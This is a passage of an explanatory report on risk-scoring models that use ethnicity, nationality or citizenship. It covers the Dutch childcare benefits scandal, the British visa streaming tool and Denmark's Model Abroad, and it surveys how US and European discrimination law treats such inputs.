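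In Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing*, PredPol replied that it does not predict drug crimes because police can enforce drug laws selectively. Feedback should be weaker for crimes such as car theft, which victims usually report. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) studied the software's effects in Los Angeles. The Markup reports that PredPol's founders found that arrest rates for people of colour were about the same whether software or human analysts chose where to patrol. This suggests that the software was no worse than the analysts, but not that either sent patrols where crime was most common.

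### Beliefs that become true

In all the cases so far, the records of what people did are inaccurate. But if a belief about a group is self-fulfilling, as it can be in the job-training model of Coate and Loury's *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (1993), the records will be accurate.

Suppose promotion to a better job is worth an extra 100 to a worker, and the cost of training for it is spread evenly across workers from 0 to 100. The employer's test gives 40% of trained workers a clear pass and the other 60% an unclear result. It gives 20% of untrained workers an unclear result and the other 80% a clear fail. Employers promote everyone who clearly passes, but they promote workers with unclear results only if they expect at least 75% of those workers to be trained.

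If employers believe that 80% of a group has trained, they estimate that 92% of its members with unclear results are trained, and promote them. Training then raises a worker's chance of promotion from 20% to 100%, which is worth 80, so the 80% of workers whose training costs less than that train. If employers believe that only 40% of another group has trained, they estimate that 67% of its members with unclear results are trained, and promote only those who clearly pass. Training then raises the chance of promotion from zero to 40%, so only 40% of the group trains. Employers' beliefs about both groups are therefore correct, even though the groups started out identical.

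A random audit would confirm the difference. Requiring employers to promote both groups at the same rate might remove it, but Coate and Loury show that this requirement can fail. If employers meet the target by lowering the standard for the second group, its members may have less reason to train.

There are different kinds of evidence that this happens outside the model. Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018), in *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, created statistical discrimination in a simple laboratory labour market and found that subsidies for hiring the disadvantaged group practically eliminated it. *Overconfidence and Prejudice* (2019) cites three other studies as evidence that stereotypes can be self-fulfilling. Something similar could happen in lending. A lender that charges a group higher interest because it expects defaults may cause some of those defaults,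 since higher rates make loans harder to repay.

### Differences that survive careful measurement

Some recorded differences reflect real ones. The random tax audits suggest that Black claimants overclaim refundable credits at a higher rate than others, and that their returns more often break the rules on claiming children. These errors may be accidental, or the fault of a tax preparer. However, the IRS's ordinary audits exaggerated the difference. The IRS audited Black claimants 2.9 times as often as others, but would have audited them 1.9 times as often if it had selected the returns with the largest true overclaims.

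Selective checking is less likely to distort records of loan defaults than records of fraud, because a lender knows whether each borrower has repaid. Uneven checking is therefore an unlikely explanation for the finding by Coots and colleagues that Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers at the same interest rate.

To show that two groups really commit fraud at different rates, an agency would need to check random samples of both groups equally thoroughly and record fraud itself rather than suspicion or unanswered letters. It would also need to check about 8,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between fraud rates of 5% and 6%, which may be impossible if one group is a small ethnic minority.

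Critics who call a base rate biased may mean that the figure is wrong, or that it is accurate but results from past injustice. Random checks can settle only the first claim. If 10% of Group A would default because employers long kept its members out of well-paid jobs, a lender that approved applicants at random would still record a 10% default rate. Whether the lender may hold that rate against an applicant is a moral and legal question. In Coate and Loury's model the base rate is also accurate, but it depends on how employers treat the group now, so employers could change it by acting together.

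## What happened when public agencies scored people by nationality?

Agencies in the Netherlands, Britain and Denmark have used nationality, or ties to foreign countries, to decide which cases to check more closely. Dutch tax officials were looking for incorrect childcare benefit claims, British officials were sorting visa applications, and Danish officials were looking for people receiving benefits they were not entitled to. In each country, critics accused the agency of discrimination. The greatest documented harm was in the Netherlands, largely because of what officials did to parents after the model had selected them.

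### The Dutch childcare benefits model

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. It covers up to 96% for families on low incomes and about a third for families on high incomes. The tax authorities pay in advance and calculate the exact amount afterwards, so a family can owe money without having done anything wrong.

In 2013, the Dutch government tightened its checks after a scandal over address fraud by criminal gangs, which the media called the "Bulgarian fraud". In May, the state secretary for finance announced nine measures, including refusing advances to applicants with a raised fraud risk. According to *Principes voor profilering* (2026), a report by the Dutch State Commission against Discrimination and Racism, a law introduced that year also widened the definition of fraud in social security to include culpable failures to supply information,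 so officials could treat mistakes as fraud.

The tax authorities began using a "risk classification model" in the same year. Amnesty International's investigation *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the model scored applications and renewals by how likely they were to be inaccurate. One of its inputs was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants who were not Dutch citizens received higher scores.

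This input recorded only nationality, so a Dutch citizen with Moroccan parents counted as a "yes", even with a Moroccan passport as well. But because nationality overlaps with ethnicity, Amnesty International considers the input's use racial profiling.

The model was partly self-learning, meaning it adjusted its formula automatically as new cases came in. If such a model learns from the results of officials' checks, it can reproduce their habits, as with the agency that checked Group A four times as often as Group B. The officials who reviewed high-scoring applications could not see which facts had produced the score, so they did not know whether a family had been flagged for an implausible number of childcare hours or for a foreign passport.

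Amnesty International argues that the citizenship input reveals an assumption, by the people who built or used the model, that foreigners are more likely to cheat. That may be true, but a developer can also include an input to test whether it improves predictions. Parents who read Dutch poorly may be more likely to fill in a form wrongly, so non-citizens could make errors more often without committing more fraud. Higher scores for non-citizens would then be accurate as predictions of error. But officials who found an error could label the parent a fraudster, however small the error was.

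### What the privacy regulator found

In a July 2020 report, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the tax authorities had broken the law by using citizenship in the risk model and by using applicants' nationality to look for organised fraud. It judged both practices discriminatory. The tax authorities should also have deleted their records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities in 2014, but in May 2018 they still held them for about 1.4 million people. In December 2021, the regulator fined the tax authorities €2.75 million for these violations.

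Only legal residents can claim childcare benefits, so the tax authorities had a reason to ask about an applicant's status. But citizenship is a poor test of legal residence. A Spanish nurse living and working legally in Utrecht could claim the benefit, yet the model would have counted her as a non-citizen. Officials could have directly checked whether she had the right to live in the country.

The tax authorities stopped using nationality in the model in October 2018, before the regulator published its findings. The government later accepted responsibility for the wider scandal. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the cabinet fell the next month. The government also announced fixed compensation for each victim, which Amnesty International criticised for offering no specific redress for discrimination.

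### The score and the recovery rules

When a family got a high score, the tax authorities suspended its payments and investigated. A family receiving €1,200 a month might then have to find the money elsewhere or take a child out of day care, even if the investigation later found nothing wrong.

The rules for recovering payments did further damage. The tax authorities could reclaim everything they had paid a family and stop future payments if a signature was missing from the childcare contract, or if the parents paid their own share of the cost late or incompletely. For example, a family with a childcare bill of €15,000 could have to repay all the support it had received because it had failed to pay €100 of its own share.

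| | Low-income family | High-income family |
|---|---|---|
| Childcare bill | €15,000 | €15,000 |
| Benefit received | €14,400 | €5,000 |
| Family's own share | €600 | €10,000 |
| Part of own share left unpaid | €100 | €100 |
| Amount the authorities could reclaim | €14,400 | €5,000 |

The poorer family owes 144 times the amount it failed to pay, almost three times what the richer family owes for the same mistake. If officials had also labelled the parents as fraudsters, a debt of more than €3,000 automatically counted as evidence of intent or gross negligence, and these parents could not repay in instalments. Amnesty International found that the tax authorities used the €3,000 threshold only to process thousands of requests for payment plans faster.

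Officials also had a financial reason to be harsh, because the tax authorities had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to pay for the new detection methods. Parents who asked which document was missing often got no answer. Some parents lost their jobs or homes, and some marriages broke down.

To see how the score and the recovery rules each contributed, suppose non-citizens make up 20% of applicants but 40% of the 1,000 families officials investigate, because the model uses citizenship as an input. Suppose also that officials find minor errors in 30% of each group's files. They then reclaim everything from 300 families, 120 of them non-citizen. If removing citizenship from the model cut non-citizens' share of investigations to 20%, officials would still reclaim everything from 300 families, but only 60 would be non-citizen. If the government instead kept the model and reclaimed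 only the amounts in error, all 300 families would owe small amounts, but non-citizens would still be investigated and have their payments suspended about 2.7 times as often as citizens.

The score can explain why some groups suffered more than others, but small errors ruined families because of the recovery rules. Amnesty International does not blame the model for all the harm. Officials also chose families to investigate in other ways, such as by looking into the clients of childcare agencies they suspected of fraud.

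By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims of the benefits system as a whole, and 19,000 of them had received at least €30,000 each. The total does not measure how many people the model selected because of their nationality. People with an immigrant background and families on low incomes suffered disproportionately, but many of the victims were Dutch citizens.

### The British visa streaming tool

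From 2015 to August 2020, the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, used a "streaming tool" to rate visa applications green, amber or red. Nationality was one of its inputs, and the department kept a list of nationalities it considered higher risk. Officials made the final decisions, but a red rating brought closer scrutiny and usually a longer wait.

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and Foxglove, a group that brings legal cases about technology, challenged the tool in court in 2020. They argued that it discriminated by race and that its ratings reinforced themselves. Refusals and immigration breaches counted against a nationality, which led to more red ratings, closer scrutiny and more refusals.

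Suppose applicants of two nationalities are equally likely to obey the rules, and officials refuse 15% of applications after an ordinary review but 30% after a sceptical one. If the tool sends all applications from the first nationality to sceptical review and all those from the second to ordinary review, their refusal rates will be 30% and 15%. The following year, the department can cite the higher rate as evidence that the first nationality is riskier.

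This differs from the feedback in the benefit fraud example, where investigators found more real fraud because they made more checks. A visa refusal records the judgement of an official who may have already seen the red rating, and the applicant may have done nothing wrong. The department also cannot discover its mistakes by waiting, because refused applicants have no chance to show that they would have left on time.

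The government defended itself against the discrimination claim by relying on an exception in the Equality Act 2010, Britain's main discrimination law. The Act generally forbids public bodies to discriminate by race, which it defines to include nationality and ethnic or national origins. But it lets ministers authorise officials carrying out immigration functions to treat people differently by nationality or origin, though not by skin colour.

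Immigration law has to distinguish between nationalities, which is an obvious argument for some such exception. Britain, for example, requires visas for visitors from some countries but not others. But a rule that Nigerians need a visa applies openly to all Nigerians, while a red rating treats a particular Nigerian as less believable because of what other Nigerians are thought to have done. Permitting the visa rule does not show that the rating is accurate or fair.

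No court decided whether the exception covered the tool. In August 2020, before the case reached a hearing, the Home Office agreed to stop using the tool and redesign the process, without accepting the allegations. The interim replacement did not use nationality and sorted applications by facts about the individual, such as previous travel. Nationality may still have influenced the results indirectly, because people whose passports give them access to few countries have had fewer chances to travel.

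### Denmark's Model Abroad

Denmark's benefits agency, Udbetaling Danmark, pays pensions, housing benefit, child allowances and other benefits, which a company called ATP administers on its behalf. A joint data unit links public registers on millions of residents, including the relatives and housemates of claimants. According to Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024), the data in these registers include citizenship, place of birth, changes of address, family relationships, income, health and education.

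The agency uses this information to build models that pick out people at higher risk of receiving benefits through fraud or error. Their names go on what staff call a "wonderlist", and investigators look into their cases. By 2019, the agency was reportedly using about 60 such models. One, Model Abroad, scores people's ties to countries outside the European Economic Area (the European Union, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

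Foreign ties are relevant to some benefit rules because a person may lose a benefit by moving abroad, and someone with a home and family in another country may be more likely to move there without telling the agency. But the same ties are normal for immigrants who live permanently in Denmark. A woman in Copenhagen with parents in Turkey has ties outside the European Economic Area, while one with parents in Spain does not, even if both spend the same number of weeks abroad. Travel or residence records would be more direct evidence of where someone lives, but the agency would have to collect even more information.

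Models like this can work well even if, as critics often point out, most of the people they flag turn out to have done nothing wrong. Suppose 1% of all recipients are drawing benefits wrongly, and a model picks out a group in which 10% are. Nine out of ten investigations will involve innocent people (a false discovery rate of 90%), but the model will find ten times as many cases as the same number of random checks would. Judging a model requires knowing how often random checks would have found a case, and what share of innocent people of foreign origin face an investigation compared with other innocent people.

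The harm done by a false alarm also depends on what the investigation involves. A short letter does much less harm than months of questions about who sleeps in the house. Amnesty International describes repeated reassessments of people's eligibility, anonymous reports from neighbours and the use of social media to investigate claims, and it found that the constant scrutiny causes recipients stress and anxiety.

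Some of the disadvantages that Amnesty International describes come from Danish law and would remain if the agency switched off Model Abroad. The law requires parents to have lived in the country for a long time before they can claim full child benefits, which mainly affects refugees from countries such as Syria and Afghanistan.

In response to the criticism, the agency said that using citizenship as an input does not involve processing sensitive personal data. European data protection law gives special protection to data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, and citizenship is not on its list of protected categories. But the agency links citizenship to place of birth and family relationships, and together these can reveal ethnic origin fairly reliably. The reply also concerns privacy law, while the complaint is about discrimination. An agency may be allowed to hold information and still break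 the law by using it to decide whom to investigate.

### The Dutch State Commission's advice

The childcare benefits scandal was one reason the Netherlands set up its State Commission against Discrimination and Racism in 2022. The government asked the commission to consider whether agencies should be banned from using ethnicity to fight fraud, and whether they could use race and nationality in profiles only to protect or support people.

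In May 2026, the commission went beyond the question about ethnicity and advised the government to stop all current and planned uses of data-driven profiling, whatever the inputs. It defined such profiling as using data to sort people into groups by shared characteristics or behaviour. It recommended random checks, or checks on everyone, instead.

NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026) describes the commission's advice as a temporary halt until safeguards are in place. The commission's own wording is somewhat stronger. It accepts that the government may decide to use profiling again, but only after showing that each use is necessary and proportionate and has no direct or indirect discriminatory effects. The commission also says an independent central regulator should check profiles before use, including whether the same people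 keep coming under suspicion from several agencies at once.

Much of the commission's case is that problems continued after the benefits scandal. It cites the checks on Dutch student grants, which disproportionately affected students with a migration background. In 2023, a judgment in The Hague went against ethnic profiling by border police, and the commission objects that ministers read it narrowly, treating it as irrelevant to data-driven profiling in general. The commission also doubts that agencies can regulate themselves. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that examines algorithms, found in 2025 that government bodies had rated only 13 of their 370 algorithms as high-risk.

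The Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme also argues that agencies often have no evidence that profiling works better than random checks. This is a good reason to demand evidence, but it does not show that profiling fails. An agency with accurate base rates can find more fraud by using them, as the tax authority did by inspecting only Group A. An agency that never makes random checks cannot know whether its profile works better than chance, because those checks are the best way to find out.

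Profiling may also lead people outside the profile to cheat more, if they think nobody will check them. In the tax example, Group A has 10,000 members and a fraud rate of 2%, while the other 90,000 taxpayers have a rate of 1%. Suppose that inspecting only Group A cuts its rate to 1.5% but raises everyone else's to 1.1%. Group A then commits 50 fewer frauds and the others commit 90 more, so total fraud rises by 40 cases, even though inspectors still find more fraud per check than random checks would. The commission presents this as a theoretical possibility, and the result depends on how strongly each group reacts.

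The commission supports using data on ethnicity to measure inequality, provided that people consent and have a say in how agencies use the information. It is more doubtful about using profiling to help people, for example by finding families who may need support. It argues that agencies have little control over the effects of their profiles, and that information collected to help someone may later count against them.

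### The government's response

The government had not accepted or rejected the advice by the summer of 2026. On 10 June, a member of parliament proposed a motion calling on the government to carry out the commission's recommendations (Beckerman, 2026, *Motie van het lid Beckerman*). In a letter to parliament dated 2 July, the interior minister, Pieter Heerma, wrote that the cabinet would respond jointly to the advice on profiling and the commission's final report, published in June (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2026, *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*). He could not yet give a date.

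Members of the Dutch Senate met the former commissioners on 29 September and mainly asked what had become of their recommendations. The commission's former vice-chair, Mirko Noordegraaf, saw some progress, according to the Senate's account of the meeting, *Gesprek over tegengaan discriminatie en racisme* (Eerste Kamer, 2026). He said that agencies which had examined their own work with the commission's discrimination test had changed their policies and procedures, but that the test should be more obligatory. In mid-October, the interior ministry's next progress letter, *Voortgangsbrief discriminatie en racisme oktober 2026* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2026), still dealt with the timetable for the cabinet's response.

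Meanwhile, the ministry is looking into what it would take to offer all government bodies a tool that checks whether an algorithm selects some groups more often than others. It is also preparing to extend the Dutch equal treatment law to more government actions. At present, people who suspect that an agency singled them out for a check can take the case to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights only if it concerns race and social security. Otherwise they have to go to an administrative court, which many cannot afford. The minister expects to publish a draft of the new law for consultation in the first half of 2027.

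## May a US lender or employer use ethnicity or national origin as an input?

A US bank may generally consider an applicant's citizenship when deciding on a loan, as the Dutch tax authorities did when checking childcare benefit claims. It may not consider the applicant's ethnicity or the country their family came from, even if that would make its predictions more accurate. Employers face a similar ban, while immigration agents have more freedom.

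Most of the rules come from three federal laws. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers all kinds of lending, the Fair Housing Act covers renting, selling and mortgages, and Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers hiring, pay and dismissal. All three forbid discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. None lists ethnicity separately, but courts usually protect it as race, national origin or both.

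### Disparate treatment by a formula

To win a disparate treatment case, a person must show that an organisation deliberately treated them worse because of a protected characteristic. This is usually hard because an employer accused of rejecting someone for being Mexican will give another reason, and the court has to decide whether to believe it. If ethnicity is an input to a score, the person can use the formula to prove their case.

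In the earlier example, two loan applicants both scored 640, but an aware model estimated 620 for the one from Group A and 630 for the one from Group B. A lender that requires 625 would refuse the first and approve the second only because of their group, which is disparate treatment however good the model is.

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, forbids lenders to consider race or national origin "in any aspect of a credit transaction", except where the law permits or requires it (Code of Federal Regulations, 2012). According to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the 2026 revision ends claims based on disparate impact but keeps liability for disparate treatment and for using a proxy with intent to discriminate. It also lets lenders continue to measure how their decisions affect different groups.

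Employers may not use ethnicity even as one input among a hundred, because Title VII has since 1991 prohibited employment decisions in which a protected characteristic is a motivating factor. Congress also banned employers from adjusting employment test scores by race or national origin. It was mainly reacting to a practice that raised minority applicants' scores, but the ban also covers adjustments that lower them. An employer who followed Phelps's formula, which pulls each applicant's test result towards the average of their ethnic group, would break this ban.

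In the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), several federal agencies stated that existing laws apply to automated systems as they do to other practices. The Justice Department had already told a court that the Fair Housing Act covers algorithms that screen tenants.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act lets lenders use age in a statistically sound credit-scoring system, as long as the system does not count old age against an applicant. Congress could have written a similar exception for race or national origin, but it did not.

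### *Manhart* and true generalisations

The leading case on accurate group statistics concerned pensions at the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power, which had about 2,000 female and 10,000 male employees. The department knew from mortality tables and its own records that the women would live a few years longer on average, so their pensions would cost more. It therefore made each woman pay 14.84% more into the pension fund than a comparable man, which lowered her take-home pay.

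In *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that requiring women to pay more than men into a pension plan violated Title VII. The justices accepted that women live longer on average. But Title VII forbids discrimination against "any individual", and many of the women would die earlier than the average man, getting nothing back for the extra they had paid throughout their careers. The majority wrote, "Even a true generalization about the class is an insufficient reason" for disqualifying someone it does not fit.

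The department replied that it could not know in advance which women would die early, and that if everyone paid the same, men as a group would subsidise women as a group. The majority answered that insurance always works this way, since healthy employees subsidise the medical costs of sick ones and unmarried employees subsidise pensions for other people's widows. It said Congress decides which subsidies are fair, and Congress had ruled out sorting employees by sex.

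The department also argued that it was charging for longevity, not sex. But it had used only sex to calculate the extra 14.84%, although many other factors affect how long a person lives. A model that used sex as one of many inputs would still fail the Court's test, which is whether the employer would have treated the person differently if only their sex had been different. The department could not rely on the cost of women's pensions either, because Title VII has no defence for discrimination that saves money.

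Chief Justice Warren Burger, dissenting in part, distinguished pensions from hiring. A woman who wants a job that involves heavy lifting can prove that she is strong, whatever the average woman can lift, but she cannot prove in advance that she will die young. Burger therefore thought an employer should be free to use reliable averages for pensions. His distinction matters for risk scores because a loan applicant cannot prove in advance that he will repay either. The majority rejected Burger's argument and held that employers may not predict individual risks from the characteristics that Title VII protects.

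The reasoning in *Manhart* applies fully to ethnicity and national origin in employment. Title VII lists race and national origin in the same sentence as sex, and the majority observed that actuaries could surely also find differences in life expectancy by race and national origin. An employer therefore could not charge members of an ethnic group extra because the group lives longer on average, just as it could not charge women extra for that reason. *Manhart* does not decide lending cases, since it interprets a different law, but Regulation B leads to the same result.

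The Court limited its ruling in other ways. It refused to order refunds, partly because sudden liabilities could ruin pension funds. It also left an employer free to give each retiree an equal sum to spend on the open market, where an insurer might still charge women more. But in *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983), it held that an employer may not offer women smaller monthly pensions than men, even through an outside insurer. By the same logic, an employer that buys a discriminatory score from another company is still responsible for using it.

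### Occupational qualifications and citizenship

Title VII lets an employer use religion, sex or national origin where it is a "bona fide occupational qualification", meaning one reasonably necessary to the normal running of the business. The exception does not cover race or colour. In the 1964 debates, two senators gave the example of a French restaurant that prefers a French cook.

Courts read the exception narrowly, and it would rarely help anyone building a risk score. Suppose a restaurant chain finds that 80% of its French cooks stay for a year, compared with 70% of the others. French origin helps predict who will stay, but most other cooks stay too, so the chain does not need French cooks to operate. If it wants cooks who can make a good béchamel, it can test applicants for that skill directly.

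Citizenship is a larger gap in the protection against national origin discrimination. Farah, a clothing manufacturer, refused to hire Cecilia Espinoza, a Mexican citizen living lawfully in San Antonio, as a seamstress because it hired only US citizens. In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing Co.* (1973), the Supreme Court held that this was not national origin discrimination under Title VII. More than 96% of Farah's San Antonio employees were of Mexican ancestry, and Farah would have hired Espinoza if she had become a US citizen, which would not have changed her national origin.

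The justices added that a citizenship rule is unlawful if its purpose or effect is to discriminate by national origin. An employer that hired only citizens but made an exception for Canadians would probably be breaking the law.

In 1986, Congress limited employers' use of citizenship in hiring. Employers must check that everyone they hire may work in the United States, but those with at least four employees generally may not prefer citizens to refugees or to most permanent residents. Exceptions include jobs for which a law or government contract requires a citizen. People on temporary work visas do not have this protection. A hiring model that uses whether an applicant is a US citizen as an input would therefore often be unlawful under the 1986 law rather than Title VII.

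### Immigration status in lending

Lenders have more freedom because Regulation B lets them ask about an applicant's immigration status and consider the answer, according to *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* in the manual of the FDIC, a bank regulator. For example, someone whose work permit expires in 18 months may lose the income needed to repay a five-year loan.

In October 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, and the Justice Department warned that policies on immigration status could amount to discrimination by race or national origin. They gave the example of a lender that considers how long an applicant has had a Social Security number, which could serve as a proxy. They withdrew the warning in January 2026. The CFPB's *Withdrawal of Joint Statement on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (2026) says the warning might have given lenders the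 false impression that the Act limits their use of immigration status. In June, the CFPB told lenders that they may, and sometimes must, consider immigration status when they judge whether a borrower can repay a mortgage or certain other credit, according to PolicyRisk's *Lenders Told to Weigh Immigration Status for Loans* (2026).

The withdrawal notice has no legal force and states that borrowers' rights under the Act are unchanged. Under Regulation B, in the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, lenders may consider any information they obtain, but they still may not use it to discriminate on a prohibited basis. A bank may ask every applicant for proof of immigration status, but if it asks only people with Spanish surnames, it is selecting them by ethnicity.

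A lender also has to distinguish between whether an applicant is a US citizen and what other nationality the applicant has. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender may not refuse credit because someone comes from a particular country. This rule would probably allow the Dutch yes-or-no citizenship input, but probably not a list of high-risk nationalities like the one the British Home Office kept.

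Other laws may still protect noncitizens. Section 1981, a civil rights law from 1866, gives everyone the same right to make contracts as white citizens. Courts disagree about whether it stops private companies from discriminating against noncitizens. In 1987, a federal appeals court ruled that it did not, in a case about a bank that had refused a credit card to an Indian citizen living permanently in the United States. California's main law on discrimination by businesses directly covers citizenship and immigration status, with an exception for what federal law requires. In *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states stress that federal agencies cannot rewrite state laws by issuing guidance.

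### Strict scrutiny of government decisions

Public bodies must also obey the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. When a government treats people differently by race or ethnicity, courts apply strict scrutiny. The government must show a compelling reason and show that its use of race or ethnicity is narrowly tailored, meaning it goes no further than necessary.

A US tax agency that inspected only Group A, as in the earlier example, would almost certainly lose in court. Random checks would catch nine fewer fraudsters, but even if a judge thought that difference was important enough to justify singling out Group A, the agency could look for suspicious tax returns instead.

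The Supreme Court considered actual base rates in *Craig v. Boren* (1976). Oklahoma let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21, and defended the rule with arrest figures for drunk driving. Police had arrested 2% of men aged 18 to 20, about 11 times the 0.18% rate for women. The Court still struck down the law because being male was a poor guide to whether someone drove drunk. Courts review sex classifications less strictly than racial ones, so a similar argument based on ethnicity would face a harder test.

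In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ended the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that universities may not use race as a negative or as a stereotype. In his view, the two universities had assumed that students of a particular race bring a particular outlook. Applicants may still describe how race has affected their lives, and a university may give credit for the courage or determination this shows, but it must judge each applicant as an individual.

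Roberts also criticised the universities' ethnic categories, noting that the "Asian" category combined South Asians with East Asians. Risk models that use such broad categories have the same problem, as the heart-disease equations showed.

Strict scrutiny applies to every racial classification by a government, whether or not the statistics behind it are correct. A government that defends an accurate default rate as a measurement rather than a stereotype would still need a compelling reason and narrow tailoring. Accuracy may help it show that its policy works.

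### Immigration stops

The Supreme Court has been more willing to let immigration agents consider ethnicity. In *United States v. Brignoni-Ponce* (1975), Border Patrol officers had stopped a car in southern California only because its occupants looked Mexican. Under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, officers need reasonable suspicion based on specific facts to stop someone briefly. The Court held that Mexican appearance alone did not meet this standard, because many US citizens look Mexican.

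However, the Court allowed agents to count Mexican appearance as a "relevant factor" alongside others, such as a heavily loaded car or passengers trying to hide. According to SCOTUSblog, the justices relied on government estimates that between 1 and 12 million people were in the country illegally and that 85% of them were Mexican citizens. But an agent looking at a car needs to know what share of people who look Mexican are in the country illegally, which could be much lower than 85%.

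The issue returned in June 2025, when immigration agents began raids at car washes, bus stops and other places around Los Angeles. In July, federal judge Maame Frimpong temporarily barred them from stopping people based only on apparent ethnicity, speaking Spanish or accented English, location and type of work, alone or in combination. The US Supreme Court suspended her order while the government appealed, in *Noem v. Vasquez Perdomo* (2025). The vote was apparently 6–3, and the majority gave no reasons.

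Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who voted with the majority, thought several circumstances together could create reasonable suspicion. He said that about 2 million of the 20 million people in the Los Angeles area were there illegally, and that many of them came from Mexico or Central America, spoke little English, gathered at certain places to look for work, and did jobs that often require no paperwork. Ethnicity could be one relevant factor, in his view, but could not create reasonable suspicion alone. He added that stops are usually brief and that people who are in the country lawfully can then go.

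Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, replied that nearly 47% of the area's population is Hispanic or Latino, and that suspicion must concern a particular person, not "a very large category of presumably innocent" people. She also disputed that the stops were brief. Two plaintiffs had tried to explain that they were US citizens, but agents pushed one against a fence with his arms twisted behind his back and took the other to a warehouse for questioning.

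On their figures, 47% of 20 million people, or 9.4 million, are Latino. Even if all 2 million illegal residents were Latino, they would make up only 21% of Latinos, so about four in five Latinos stopped at random would be in the country lawfully. The other factors could change this a great deal. If illegal residents are five times as likely as other Latinos to wait at a day-labour site, up to 57% of the Latinos waiting there could be in the country illegally. If they are only twice as likely, the maximum is 35%. Kavanaugh gave no estimate of this ratio. And if nearly everyone at the site is Latino, ethnicity adds almost nothing to what the agents can infer from the location.

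Better data would not settle the disagreement, because Sotomayor holds that statistics about a group cannot replace suspicion of an individual. Her objection resembles the majority's reasoning in *Manhart*. In her dissent from the 2023 admissions decision, she had already pointed out that the Court would let skin colour count in judging whether a person is suspicious, but not in judging what a student would contribute to a university.

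The September order did not settle the law either. Kavanaugh wrote only for himself, and he thought the plaintiffs probably had no right to seek such a broad order because they could not show that agents were likely to stop them again. In December 2025, in a footnote in *Trump v. Illinois*, he wrote that officers must not make "interior immigration stops or arrests based on race or ethnicity". Epps (2025), in *More thoughts on Justice Kavanaugh's views on race, the Fourth Amendment*, considers whether he meant to allow the use of ethnicity only near the border, as in *Brignoni-Ponce*. Epps finds this hard to reconcile with the facts, because Los Angeles and Chicago are both within the 100-mile zone that the government treats as close to the border.

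On 23 October 2026, after seeing much more evidence, Frimpong issued a new order, the US District Court for the Central District of California's *Amended Order Granting in Part Stop/Arrest Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). She found that the plaintiffs could probably prove that the government had a policy of stopping people just because they looked Latino, or Latino and working class. One witness described suspecting a place because "older Hispanic males" were hanging around there. The 2025 order relied on the Fourth Amendment, but this one also relies on the Fifth, which bars federal agents from choosing whom to stop by race alone.

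Frimpong's new order does not fully bar agents from considering ethnicity. As quoted in *Federal Judge Grants Injunction Against DHS from Conducting Stops without Suspicion* (2026), it requires agents to consider all the circumstances and forbids them to rely "solely" on a person's appearing Latino and working class. This is compatible with Kavanaugh's view that ethnicity can be one factor among several. A Dutch court, by contrast, ruled in 2023 that border police may not use ethnicity even as one factor. Frimpong's order is preliminary, it exempts checkpoints and ports of entry, and the government has appealed, as Matthews (2026) reports in *Judge blocks ICE racial profiling stops in California*.

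The table shows when federal law allows each trait to count as evidence about a person. It leaves out programmes meant to remedy past discrimination.

| | Ethnicity | National origin | Citizenship or immigration status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | No | No | Generally yes, but not as a way to select by ethnicity or national origin; courts disagree about section 1981 |
| Hiring | No | Only as a genuine occupational qualification | Employers must check the right to work, but generally may not prefer citizens to refugees or most permanent residents |
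| Immigration stops | Not alone; as one factor, yes under *Brignoni-Ponce*, though its reach is disputed | Apparent Mexican ancestry follows the same rule as ethnicity | Yes, but agents usually cannot know it before the stop |

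## May a European agency or company use ethnicity or nationality as an input?

On 14 February 2023, the Court of Appeal of The Hague ruled in *Amnesty Netherlands c.s. v The State of the Netherlands* that Dutch border police may not use ethnicity, even as one factor among several. US immigration agents may use it that way. The case concerned officers selecting airline passengers, but its reasoning applies to any risk score that uses ethnicity as an input. European law protects people less against the use of their nationality, and the level of protection depends on who uses it and for what purpose.

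### The Dutch border checks

The Royal Netherlands Marechaussee, a military police force, stops people who have just arrived from elsewhere in the Schengen area, the group of European countries without routine checks at their shared borders. Its officers are looking for people with no right to stay, and they need no grounds for suspicion to stop someone. On trains they check everyone in the carriages they choose, so it is mostly at airports that they select individuals. They select passengers using profiles of current migration routes, combined with what they notice about a passenger's behaviour.

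Two Dutch citizens brought the case together with Amnesty International and two other organisations. Officers pulled one of the citizens out of a line at Eindhoven Airport in 2018. According to Amnesty International's *Written arguments in Appeal* (2022), the officers were looking for Nigerian money smugglers, and their criteria were "non-Dutch appearance, walking quickly and smartly dressed". The other, a pilot, flew into Rotterdam four or five times in a few months of 2015, and officers checked the pilot three times.

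The State replied that officers used ethnicity only when necessary, together with other indicators, and when intelligence linked it to a particular migration route. In one of its examples, the police know that Vietnamese migrants are climbing into lorries at night to reach Britain. If officers see two people of Asian appearance walking between parked lorries at 3 a.m. at a rest stop near the border, they may decide to check them.

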